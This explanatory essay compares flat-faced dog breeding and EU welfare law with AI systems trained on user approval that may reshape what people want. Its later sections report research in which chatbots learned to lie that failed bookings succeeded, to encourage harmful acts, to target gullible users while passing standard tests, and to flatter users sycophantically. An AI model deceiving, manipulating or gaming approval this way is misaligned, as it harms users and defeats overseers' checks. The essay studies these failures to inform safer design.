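In November 2025 a group of British parliamentarians, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Animal Welfare, launched the Innate Health Assessment. As McGreevy and colleagues describe it, the assessor answers ten yes-or-no questions about whether a dog can perform basic functions, such as breathing freely at rest without audible effort and regulating its temperature without distress in ordinary conditions. Other questions cover movement, eyes, skin, sleep and reproduction. The assessment needs no special equipment, so vets, owners, breeders and inspectors can all use it.

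The assessment uses the same questions for every breed, so its standard stays fixed even if people's idea of what is normal shifts. An owner who compares a Pug's breathing only with that of other Pugs won't notice if the whole breed becomes noisier, however bad it gets, because an average Pug still sounds average. When the question is whether the dog's breathing is audibly laboured, more dogs fail as the breed gets worse. The assessment therefore measures welfare independently of what breeders like or what owners have got used to. Using the same questions for every breed also prevents breeders from avoiding the standard by creating or renaming a breed, as they can with breed-specific laws.

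The surveys of Pug owners support this reasoning. The same owners reported more trouble when asked about particular symptoms than when asked about a "problem", a word that invites comparison with other Pugs.

The assessment still depends partly on human judgement. Somebody chose the ten functions, and an owner who is used to snoring may not count it as audible effort. A young dog may pass and then fail a few years later, since a flat-faced dog's airway tends to narrow with age. The assessment can also change how dogs are bred only if somebody with power over breeding acts on the result.

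### What the European Union will ban

The European Union has now given itself some of that power. The European Parliament approved the law in April by 558 votes to 35, according to its summary, *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 22 May 2026, with the Czech Republic abstaining, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts new regulation on welfare of cats and dogs* (2026). The EU published the law on 10 August, so it entered into force on 30 August.

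The main breeding provisions of the European Union's *The welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026) take effect in stages:

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| No mating of parents with offspring, siblings, half-siblings, or grandparents with grandchildren | August 2028 |
| No animals with "excessive conformational traits" in shows | August 2028 |
| No further breeding from a female that has had two caesareans | August 2029 |
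| No breeding from animals whose excessive traits pose a high risk to their own or their offspring's welfare | July 2030 |
| Breeders must minimise the risk of producing animals with harmful genotypes | July 2036 |

The caesarean rule could affect Bulldogs considerably, since most of their litters arrive that way.

The law has some exceptions. National authorities may allow close inbreeding where a local breed with a small gene pool needs it to survive. Dogs bred for scientific research are not covered. Owners who occasionally give away a litter without advertising online are exempt from the breeding rules, but they will eventually need to have the dogs microchipped and registered like any others. Breeders who produce no more than two litters a year for the market are exempt from many of the housing and care rules but still have to follow the breeding rules. Member states may adopt stricter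 rules for their own breeders, but they can't use those rules to keep out dogs from other EU countries.

How much the law helps flat-faced dogs depends on how "excessive trait" is defined. The law names no breeds and sets no minimum muzzle length. The European Commission has until 30 June 2030 to write the definition, and it must consider scientific advice from the European Food Safety Authority as well as social and economic effects. A Commission timetable presented by Gavinelli (2026) schedules the request for that advice for 2026. Show organisers may therefore have to exclude dogs with excessive traits for almost two years before an official definition exists.

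The Commission's 2023 proposal was weaker because it expressly allowed people to keep breeding flat-faced dogs if they minimised the harm. The legal advisory group LAGECDogs criticised this clause in *EU Adopts New Rules on Dog and Cat Welfare and Traceability*. The final law leaves it out, though a lenient definition could have much the same effect.

Normalisation could also weaken enforcement. Before breeding from a dog that "might have" an excessive trait, the breeder must have it assessed by a vet, or by an independent person working under a vet's responsibility. But the breeder has to suspect a problem first, and a breeder who thinks breathing problems are normal for Pugs may never request an assessment.

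### Whether crossbreeding can reverse the harm

One round of crossbreeding seems to undo much of the damage for individual puppies. Youens and colleagues compared 51 Pugs with 51 Jugs (Pug and Jack Russell Terrier crosses) and 48 Puggles (Pug and Beagle crosses). All were British pets aged about one to eight. One vet measured and examined every dog and graded its breathing from 0 to 3 with the British exercise test.

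The breathing results for Pugs hardly overlapped with those for Jugs and Puggles. All 51 Jugs and 47 of the 48 Puggles were clear, and the remaining Puggle had a grade of 1. None of the 48 Pugs graded was clear, and half had a grade of 2 or 3, which counts as clinical disease. The researchers left out three other Pugs that had already had airway surgery. Muzzles averaged 15 per cent of the length of the cranium in Pugs, 38 per cent in Jugs and 36 per cent in Puggles. Pugs also had more trouble with their skin, eyes and kneecaps.

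The owners were volunteers, and the vet could see which kind of dog she was grading, which might have influenced borderline grades. Neither seems likely to explain so large a difference. Whether the improvement would last is less certain, because more than half of the crosses were first-generation. A first-generation cross has one copy of each gene from its Pug parent and one from the other breed. If two of these dogs mate, about a quarter of their puppies will inherit two Pug copies of any given gene, and if one mates with a Pug, about half will. Several genes affect skull shape, so later generations would vary, and some puppies would have flatter faces than their crossbred parents.

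The remedy also depends on other breeds, because if breeders had flattened every dog's face, there would have been no healthy Beagle to cross with.

### Objections to crossbreeding

Breeders created many of today's breeds by crossing older ones, and the Kennel Club effectively closed its registers to crosses only in 1971. Yet some pedigree breeders object that a cross is no longer the breed, and some breed clubs refuse to recognise dogs from outside the closed register. The Kennel Club has relaxed its rule for some health projects, including one that crossed Dalmatians with Pointers to reduce high uric acid, a problem that selection within the breed could not remove. Finland's kennel club has approved planned crosses since 1997 and accepted a project for French Bulldogs in 2023.

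Flat-faced breeds are a harder case than Dalmatians, which can be bred without their uric acid problem and still keep their spots. Giving a Pug a longer muzzle to make its airway roomier would change the face its admirers want. Breeders who regard the flat face as essential to the breed therefore have a real disagreement with reformers that health data alone will not settle.

Participants in the British survey on crossbreeding also worried about temperament and about puppies inheriting the worst of both breeds. The crossbreeding study is fairly reassuring about temperament. It found no significant differences in aggression, excitability, fearfulness or separation anxiety, and owners felt about equally close to all three kinds of dog. The crosses were easier to train, though Puggle owners were the most likely to say that their dog behaved worse than they had expected. The worry about inheriting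 the worst of both breeds has some support, and the choice of breed to cross with the Pug clearly matters. Pugs and Beagles both tend to put on weight, and 38 per cent of the Puggles were severely overweight, compared with 24 per cent of the Pugs and only one Jug.

Breeders could instead keep the breed pure and select the dogs that breathe best. In 2026, the Kennel Club began advising against breeding from any dog with a breathing grade of 2 or 3, having previously accepted grade 2 dogs with due care. If the Pugs in the crossbreeding study are typical, the new advice rules out about half the breed. Following it without bringing in outside dogs would improve breathing slowly and shrink a closed gene pool, which would speed up inbreeding. It would also do little directly for the Pug's eyes, skin and spine, since dogs are graded only on breathing.

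## Why an AI trained on approval may change what people want

The people who score an AI system's answers also talk with it, sometimes every day, so it can influence their tastes. It could therefore raise its score by changing what they count as a good answer.

### How approval becomes a training target

A reward function scores an AI system's behaviour, and training aims to maximise that score. Chatbots start as language models, programs that have learned to predict what comes next in text from large amounts of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT then trains them further. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the model more likely to produce highly rated ones. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

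People cannot rate every response, so developers often train a second model to predict which responses people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that most of the data behind such models records short-term preferences. People may have felt differently about the same responses a month later.

The effect of training on approval depends on who gives the ratings. Users rate conversations that have just affected them and in which they may have revealed a lot about themselves, whereas paid raters usually judge a conversation from outside, and the model has no information about them. Developers also have a commercial reason to use user ratings, because they are free.

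### A person whose standards can change

Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model without that assumption. At each step, the AI's action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", written θ. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can score well with a person today and badly next year.

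If the person's current state does the scoring at every step, the AI's total is:

U = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

The AI's own actions help determine θ₁, θ₂ and all the later states, so it partly chooses its own judge.

In the main example, an AI can either show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes such content, so the first push scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later push at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after n pushes is:

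−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is −100 after one push, 0 after two and 100 after three. Pushing therefore produces a net gain whenever the AI plans more than two steps ahead. At the end Bob is satisfied and rates the AI highly, though he would have refused if asked at the start.

A larger penalty for the first push only delays the result. If the penalty were 10,000 instead of 100, pushing would give a higher total score after 101 steps, which is less than four months for an assistant that someone uses once a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the change can't be reversed. If the average long-run score is sufficiently higher after the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead always does best by causing the change.

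### Scoring by the original preferences instead

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences, and ignoring the ones he has after the AI converts him, would give the AI a reason to leave him alone. That seems right, but it could also lock in the preferences he started with. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. The AI then does best by keeping him one, and by drawing him back in if he loses interest by chance. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because he would keep asking for conspiracy content.

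Initial scoring can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI serving this wish encourages him to become one. He turns out to hate it, scoring his life at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone which version of a person is right. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that people would welcome. A reluctant pupil who comes to love music, for example, might have exactly the same scores as Bob. Whether a change wrongs someone is an ethical question that the model does not answer.

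### Recommenders that move their users

An earlier study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested whether recommender systems would learn to shift users' preferences. The researchers simulated the users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Each user mostly chose items that suited their current taste, but gradually moved towards tastes they expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

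A recommender that maximised long-run engagement drove users' preferences far from where they started and into a narrow range. Another that maximised immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect.

The researchers then trained recommenders with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The new objective scored each chosen item against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random. The random recommender was a proxy for having no recommender.

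| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-run, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at engagement (the first column of numbers) would choose the long-run system without a penalty. That system scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a business that depends on engagement would probably consider it large.

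The winning total of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised system had trained on that same sum. The method also did fairly well in a better test, where the recommenders trained on an estimated model of how users change, as developers would have to do in practice. There, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to shift people, so the experiment cannot show how often real recommenders do so.

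### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with chatbots. They started with a small Llama model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process. They tried four kinds of conversation:

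- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
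- Users asked political questions that hinted at their own views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent, and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language could not distinguish this chatbot from the original.

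The researchers' remedies were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training material, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

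When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, the text almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Such text may not reflect how a model produces its answers, so it is weak evidence of any intention. But the finding suggests that developers can't rely on a system's stated concern for its users.

Most of these results involve exploiting wants or blind spots that users already had. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot's first message affects what the user does and therefore how they rate later messages, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps rather than one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. For now, the experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation,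 but poor evidence that it produces long campaigns to change people.

### Training on real users' approval

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. Users of its assistant can put a heart on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and randomly assigned users to them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

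Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the small weight and 28 per cent with the larger one. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts when closing a conversation, so a fond goodbye was an easy way to get them. The heart predictor also tended to give refusals low scores, even when refusing was the right response.

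In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it a few days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

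The warning signs resembled those in dog breeding. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch and relied on the users' approval. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The correction took days, whereas for flat-faced dogs it took more than a century to come, because this change was obvious and OpenAI still had the earlier model. A slow change in users' own preferences would be harder to notice, and no company would have a saved copy of the old preferences to restore.

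### What flattery does to people

Researchers use the term sycophancy for excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. Across the 11 models tested, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

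In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a randomly assigned chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering chatbot were 1.04 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than the others. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more, and scored 13 per cent higher on willingness to use it again.

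The other two experiments, with about 1,600 people, used imaginary disputes and found larger effects on people's judgement. In one, participants were told that the reply came from either a human or an AI. They trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

Unlike the simulations, these trials show real people approving of answers that shifted their judgement. But the trials compared flattery with disapproval, because neutral answers tended to come across as agreement, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. They also measured the effects of a single exchange, which is weak evidence of what people want a year later. And a flatterer usually tells people that they were right all along, which looks more like locking in an opinion than like Bob's conversion.

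### What real conversations show

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors worked. Software rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which fewer than one conversation in a thousand received. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent them with little change. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

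In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. The researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more distorting response. In these cases at least, training on approval would reward the wrong behaviour.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that the kinds of people who leave ratings changed.

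The researchers found some users who had acted on distorted beliefs, but no confirmed case of distorted values. Their method was very unlikely to find one because it relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation.

These measurements are somewhat old. The Claude data end in 2025, and the 11 models in the flattery study included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, now well behind the best models. Newer systems may flatter less, but the underlying incentive seems to remain. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google researchers, says that developers still rely heavily on ratings, comparisons and other signs of immediate satisfaction.

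### From an incentive to a behaviour

In the model of Carroll and colleagues, an incentive to influence people exists when every best-scoring strategy changes how they evaluate things. Real training rarely finds the best-scoring strategy, because it reinforces what the system happens to try, and the system is unlikely to try a long plan with an unpopular first step. If training rewards each reply separately, the first push to Bob scores −100, and the system learns to avoid it.

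Training on approval rewards an AI for changing what people want only if those same people give the reward. When paid raters judge a finished conversation, changing what the user wants does not by itself increase the reward. Other reward signals can also counteract approval, as they apparently did in GPT-4o until an update weakened them.

However, a chatbot could change people over the long run without planning ahead. Companies release a version, watch how people respond and keep what works, which is much how the owners of Darwin's pointers changed the breed. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. A company that kept choosing the versions that brought people back could end up favouring ones that change people, even if each version only tried to write a likeable reply.

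Training on approval has changed how deployed chatbots behave, and flattering answers can shift people's judgement, at least briefly. But nobody has yet documented a deployed chatbot that changed what its users wanted and earned better ratings as a result. Such a case would be hard to find with current methods, so the lack of a documented one is only mildly reassuring.

### Shorter planning horizons

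One proposed remedy is to shorten the planning horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. With a horizon of one or two steps, the AI gets no extra reward for converting Bob. A short horizon also rules out any kind of influence that takes longer.

But a short horizon also hides delayed harms. Clickbait attracts a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon does not prevent manipulation either, since the chatbots that learned to lie about bookings had trained on conversations only two steps long.

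Denton and colleagues instead want developers to train AI for people's long-term well-being. This conflicts less with the advice to shorten horizons than it seems to. Adding up approval over a longer period gives the AI more reward for converting Bob, but they want to replace approval with a better measure, which would have to be independent of preferences the AI has shaped.

### Penalties and eight possible objectives

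Penalizing an AI for changing people, as in the recommender study, requires an estimate of how they would have changed without it. For a video feed, designers can get a tolerable estimate from how people change when recommendations are random. It is much harder to estimate what someone would have wanted without an assistant they had used since childhood. A penalty may also discourage good changes, because it applies to any shift the designers have not listed as safe.

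Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI could maximise when preferences change. Each gives authority to a different version of the person, and all eight have serious faults.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Rewards any change that the changed person endorses |
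| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
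| Privileged reward | The version that the designers consider correct | Makes the designers choose, and can still push people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. Once converted, Bob also approves of the first push in hindsight, so even the first step toward converting him earns reward. Carroll and colleagues say that standard chatbot training resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. They also list this training under myopic reward, so these objectives match real training only loosely.

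The most cautious objective is ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). The AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person the AI could bring about rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one where any change that made it better for one version would make it worse for another. Bob's original self objects to any push, so the AI leaves him alone. But a tutor or therapy chatbot exists to change people, and a single objecting version could be enough to stop it.

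Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of whose preferences count. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a friend's bad advice usually reaches one person, while the GPT-4o update went out to a service with hundreds of millions of users.

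## Whether AI influence lasts and spreads through a population

The flattery experiments measured people's judgement straight after a single conversation. For an AI system to cause preference drift, its influence has to last, or the system has to renew it faster than it fades. The influence also has to push many people in the same direction. Researchers have followed individuals for up to ten months, but they rely mainly on mathematical models to study whole populations over longer periods.

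### What remains of a single conversation

People can pick up an opinion from an AI system that isn't openly trying to persuade them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people about as far the other way. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, even when the assistant disagreed with them.

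*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 follow-up with 2,582 people, found the same kind of shift on other subjects. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift. But in the original experiment, people took the survey within minutes of writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the effect was probably temporary.

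The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it. The believers then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 21 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in a control group that discussed something else. Two months later, belief had not significantly recovered. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old belief, about three-quarters of the effect would remain. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly and stayed lower.

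AI's persuasive effect doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that conversations with an AI reduce these beliefs even when people take the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots persuade people despite seeming like AI.

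Changes in political opinion fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political questions with GPT-4o, and about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. But when they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

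| Study | Subject | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | About 15 per cent |

Conspiracy theories may be a special case because people can remember a fact that contradicts them. In the few conversations about conspiracies that really happened, the AI did not significantly reduce belief. This is weak evidence that the AI persuaded people partly because its claims were true. Even if an AI corrects a false belief for a long time, that doesn't show it could change someone's values for as long.

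The rate of fading matters because people talk to assistants repeatedly. Suppose one conversation a month always shifts an opinion by the same amount. If 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later, the total shift levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If 90 per cent remains, it levels off at 10 times that effect. If nothing fades, it keeps growing.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

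Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated influence in everyday use. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to do this only when they could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

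After eight weeks, opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the people who had been using an ordinary chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and their opinions moved 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

The hidden campaign had few chances to work, since 40 per cent of the people in it never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt mentions of it. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

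These results are reassuring about political campaigns hidden inside a chatbot, but less so about things a chatbot does in nearly every conversation, such as flattering people or making decisions for them. The trial did not test these behaviors, which, unlike a political campaign, don't depend on a particular subject coming up.

### Whether people become more alike

AI systems could plausibly push many people in the same direction, because so many people use the same few models. If they pushed people in different directions, many individuals could change without changing the population as a whole. Writing already shows signs of a common push. Jakesch and colleagues cite studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more stock phrases. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Padmakumar and He and by Anderson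 and colleagues as evidence that groups lose variety when their members use language models.

People who write more alike do not necessarily think more alike. In the social media experiment, the biased assistant shifted what people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations, but their answers in the later survey by only about 0.2. Still, other people read the text, and developers may train new models on it, which Jakesch and colleagues warn could make those models more opinionated.

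Qiu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the people they have influenced, until the population is locked into beliefs that evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines everyone else's with their own. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on. The group never reaches the right answer if:

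number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means considering the other's estimate as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. New measurements don't correct the group, because the evidence from them grows steadily while the double-counted confidence grows exponentially.

The result depends heavily on how trust changes with group size. If the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of one hundredth, as in a simple average, the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

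They also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people, who consulted an authority without knowing that its views came from their own. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. However, language models told to trust an authority are poor stand-ins for people.

Qiu and colleagues also studied real users, drawing on about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and don't know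 why the drops occurred. The range of subjects that people raise with a chatbot is also a weak proxy for what they value.

### Assistants that remember old values

An assistant could also hold people back by treating them as the people they used to be. In the Google DeepMind study *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Their model represents values as positions on numerical scales. V is a person's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the values that would serve the person best in current circumstances. E changes as, for example, a population ages or moves from farming to industry.

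At each step, a person's values move a little at random and also respond to three pulls: from acquaintances, from the person's own experience and from the assistant. For one person with one assistant, leaving out the random part, the equations are:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant acts on its record of the person's values, so it draws the person back towards that record. The strength of this influence is α. The person learns from experience at speed w, and the assistant updates its record at speed λ.

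Suppose circumstances change at a constant speed v. After a while, the person's values and the assistant's record move at the same speed, but some way behind. To keep moving at speed v, the record must trail the person's values by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ at every step. Experience has to overcome this pull and also carry the person forward by v, so w × lag = v + αv/λ. The person's lag behind circumstances is therefore:

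(α + λ)v/(λw)

With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the lag is 0.08. Without AI influence, the lag is v/w, or 0.04, so the assistant doubles it. An assistant that updated its record completely at every step (λ = 1) would reduce the lag to 0.044.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that when everyone faces the same circumstances, people's influence on one another doesn't change the average lag. It only spreads existing values. If two groups need different values, strong social influence draws both towards an average that suits neither.

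The lag can also slow society itself. In one extension of the model, circumstances partly follow people's values, as when laws reflect what voters want. People whose values lag then hold back their institutions too, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, then under the model's default settings, change happens at a third of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, compared with half without the assistants.

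Assistants delay recovery after a sudden change in circumstances. The equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 32 steps with the default settings, compared with every 14 steps without AI. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but they also prove that the effect of any single shock fades in the basic model, so it is slow adaptation rather than lock-in in the strict sense. In one of their simulations, a strongly influenced population (α = 0.5) seems stuck with outdated values, but the simulation lasted only 150 steps, and the gap would take about 89 steps to halve with the other settings at their defaults.

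### The trust trap

One might expect people to abandon an assistant that holds them back. In the model they don't, because they judge it by how well it matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. The probability that a person relies on the assistant is:

exp(−γ(V − M)²)

When circumstances change steadily, the gap between V and M is v/λ, or 0.02. With γ at its default value of 5, people therefore rely on the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time. The gap does not depend on how strongly the assistant influences them (α). If α rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the lag would triple to 0.24, but people would rely on the assistant exactly as much as before.

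Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust trap" for a situation in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both lose touch with the user's circumstances. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any gap between the user's values and the assistant's outdated record of them. Pug owners make a similar mistake when they judge their dog's breathing by that of other Pugs.

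In the model, people are better off with the values their circumstances favour. This assumption is often doubtful. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a society that is losing its protections for human rights. In such a society, an assistant that kept people attached to their old values might do some good.

### From lag to drift

In the basic model, an assistant only pulls people towards values they used to hold, which delays changes in their values. If circumstances stop changing, its record of their values catches up, the pull disappears, and people's values settle at those that circumstances favour.

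Real assistants may have one, whether from their training data, their developers' choices or the incentive to win approval. Tomašev and colleagues model a case in which developers give every assistant the same fixed set of values. If the developers' values count as much as the user's in the assistant's record, people end up halfway between the values their circumstances favour and those the developers chose, under the model's default settings.

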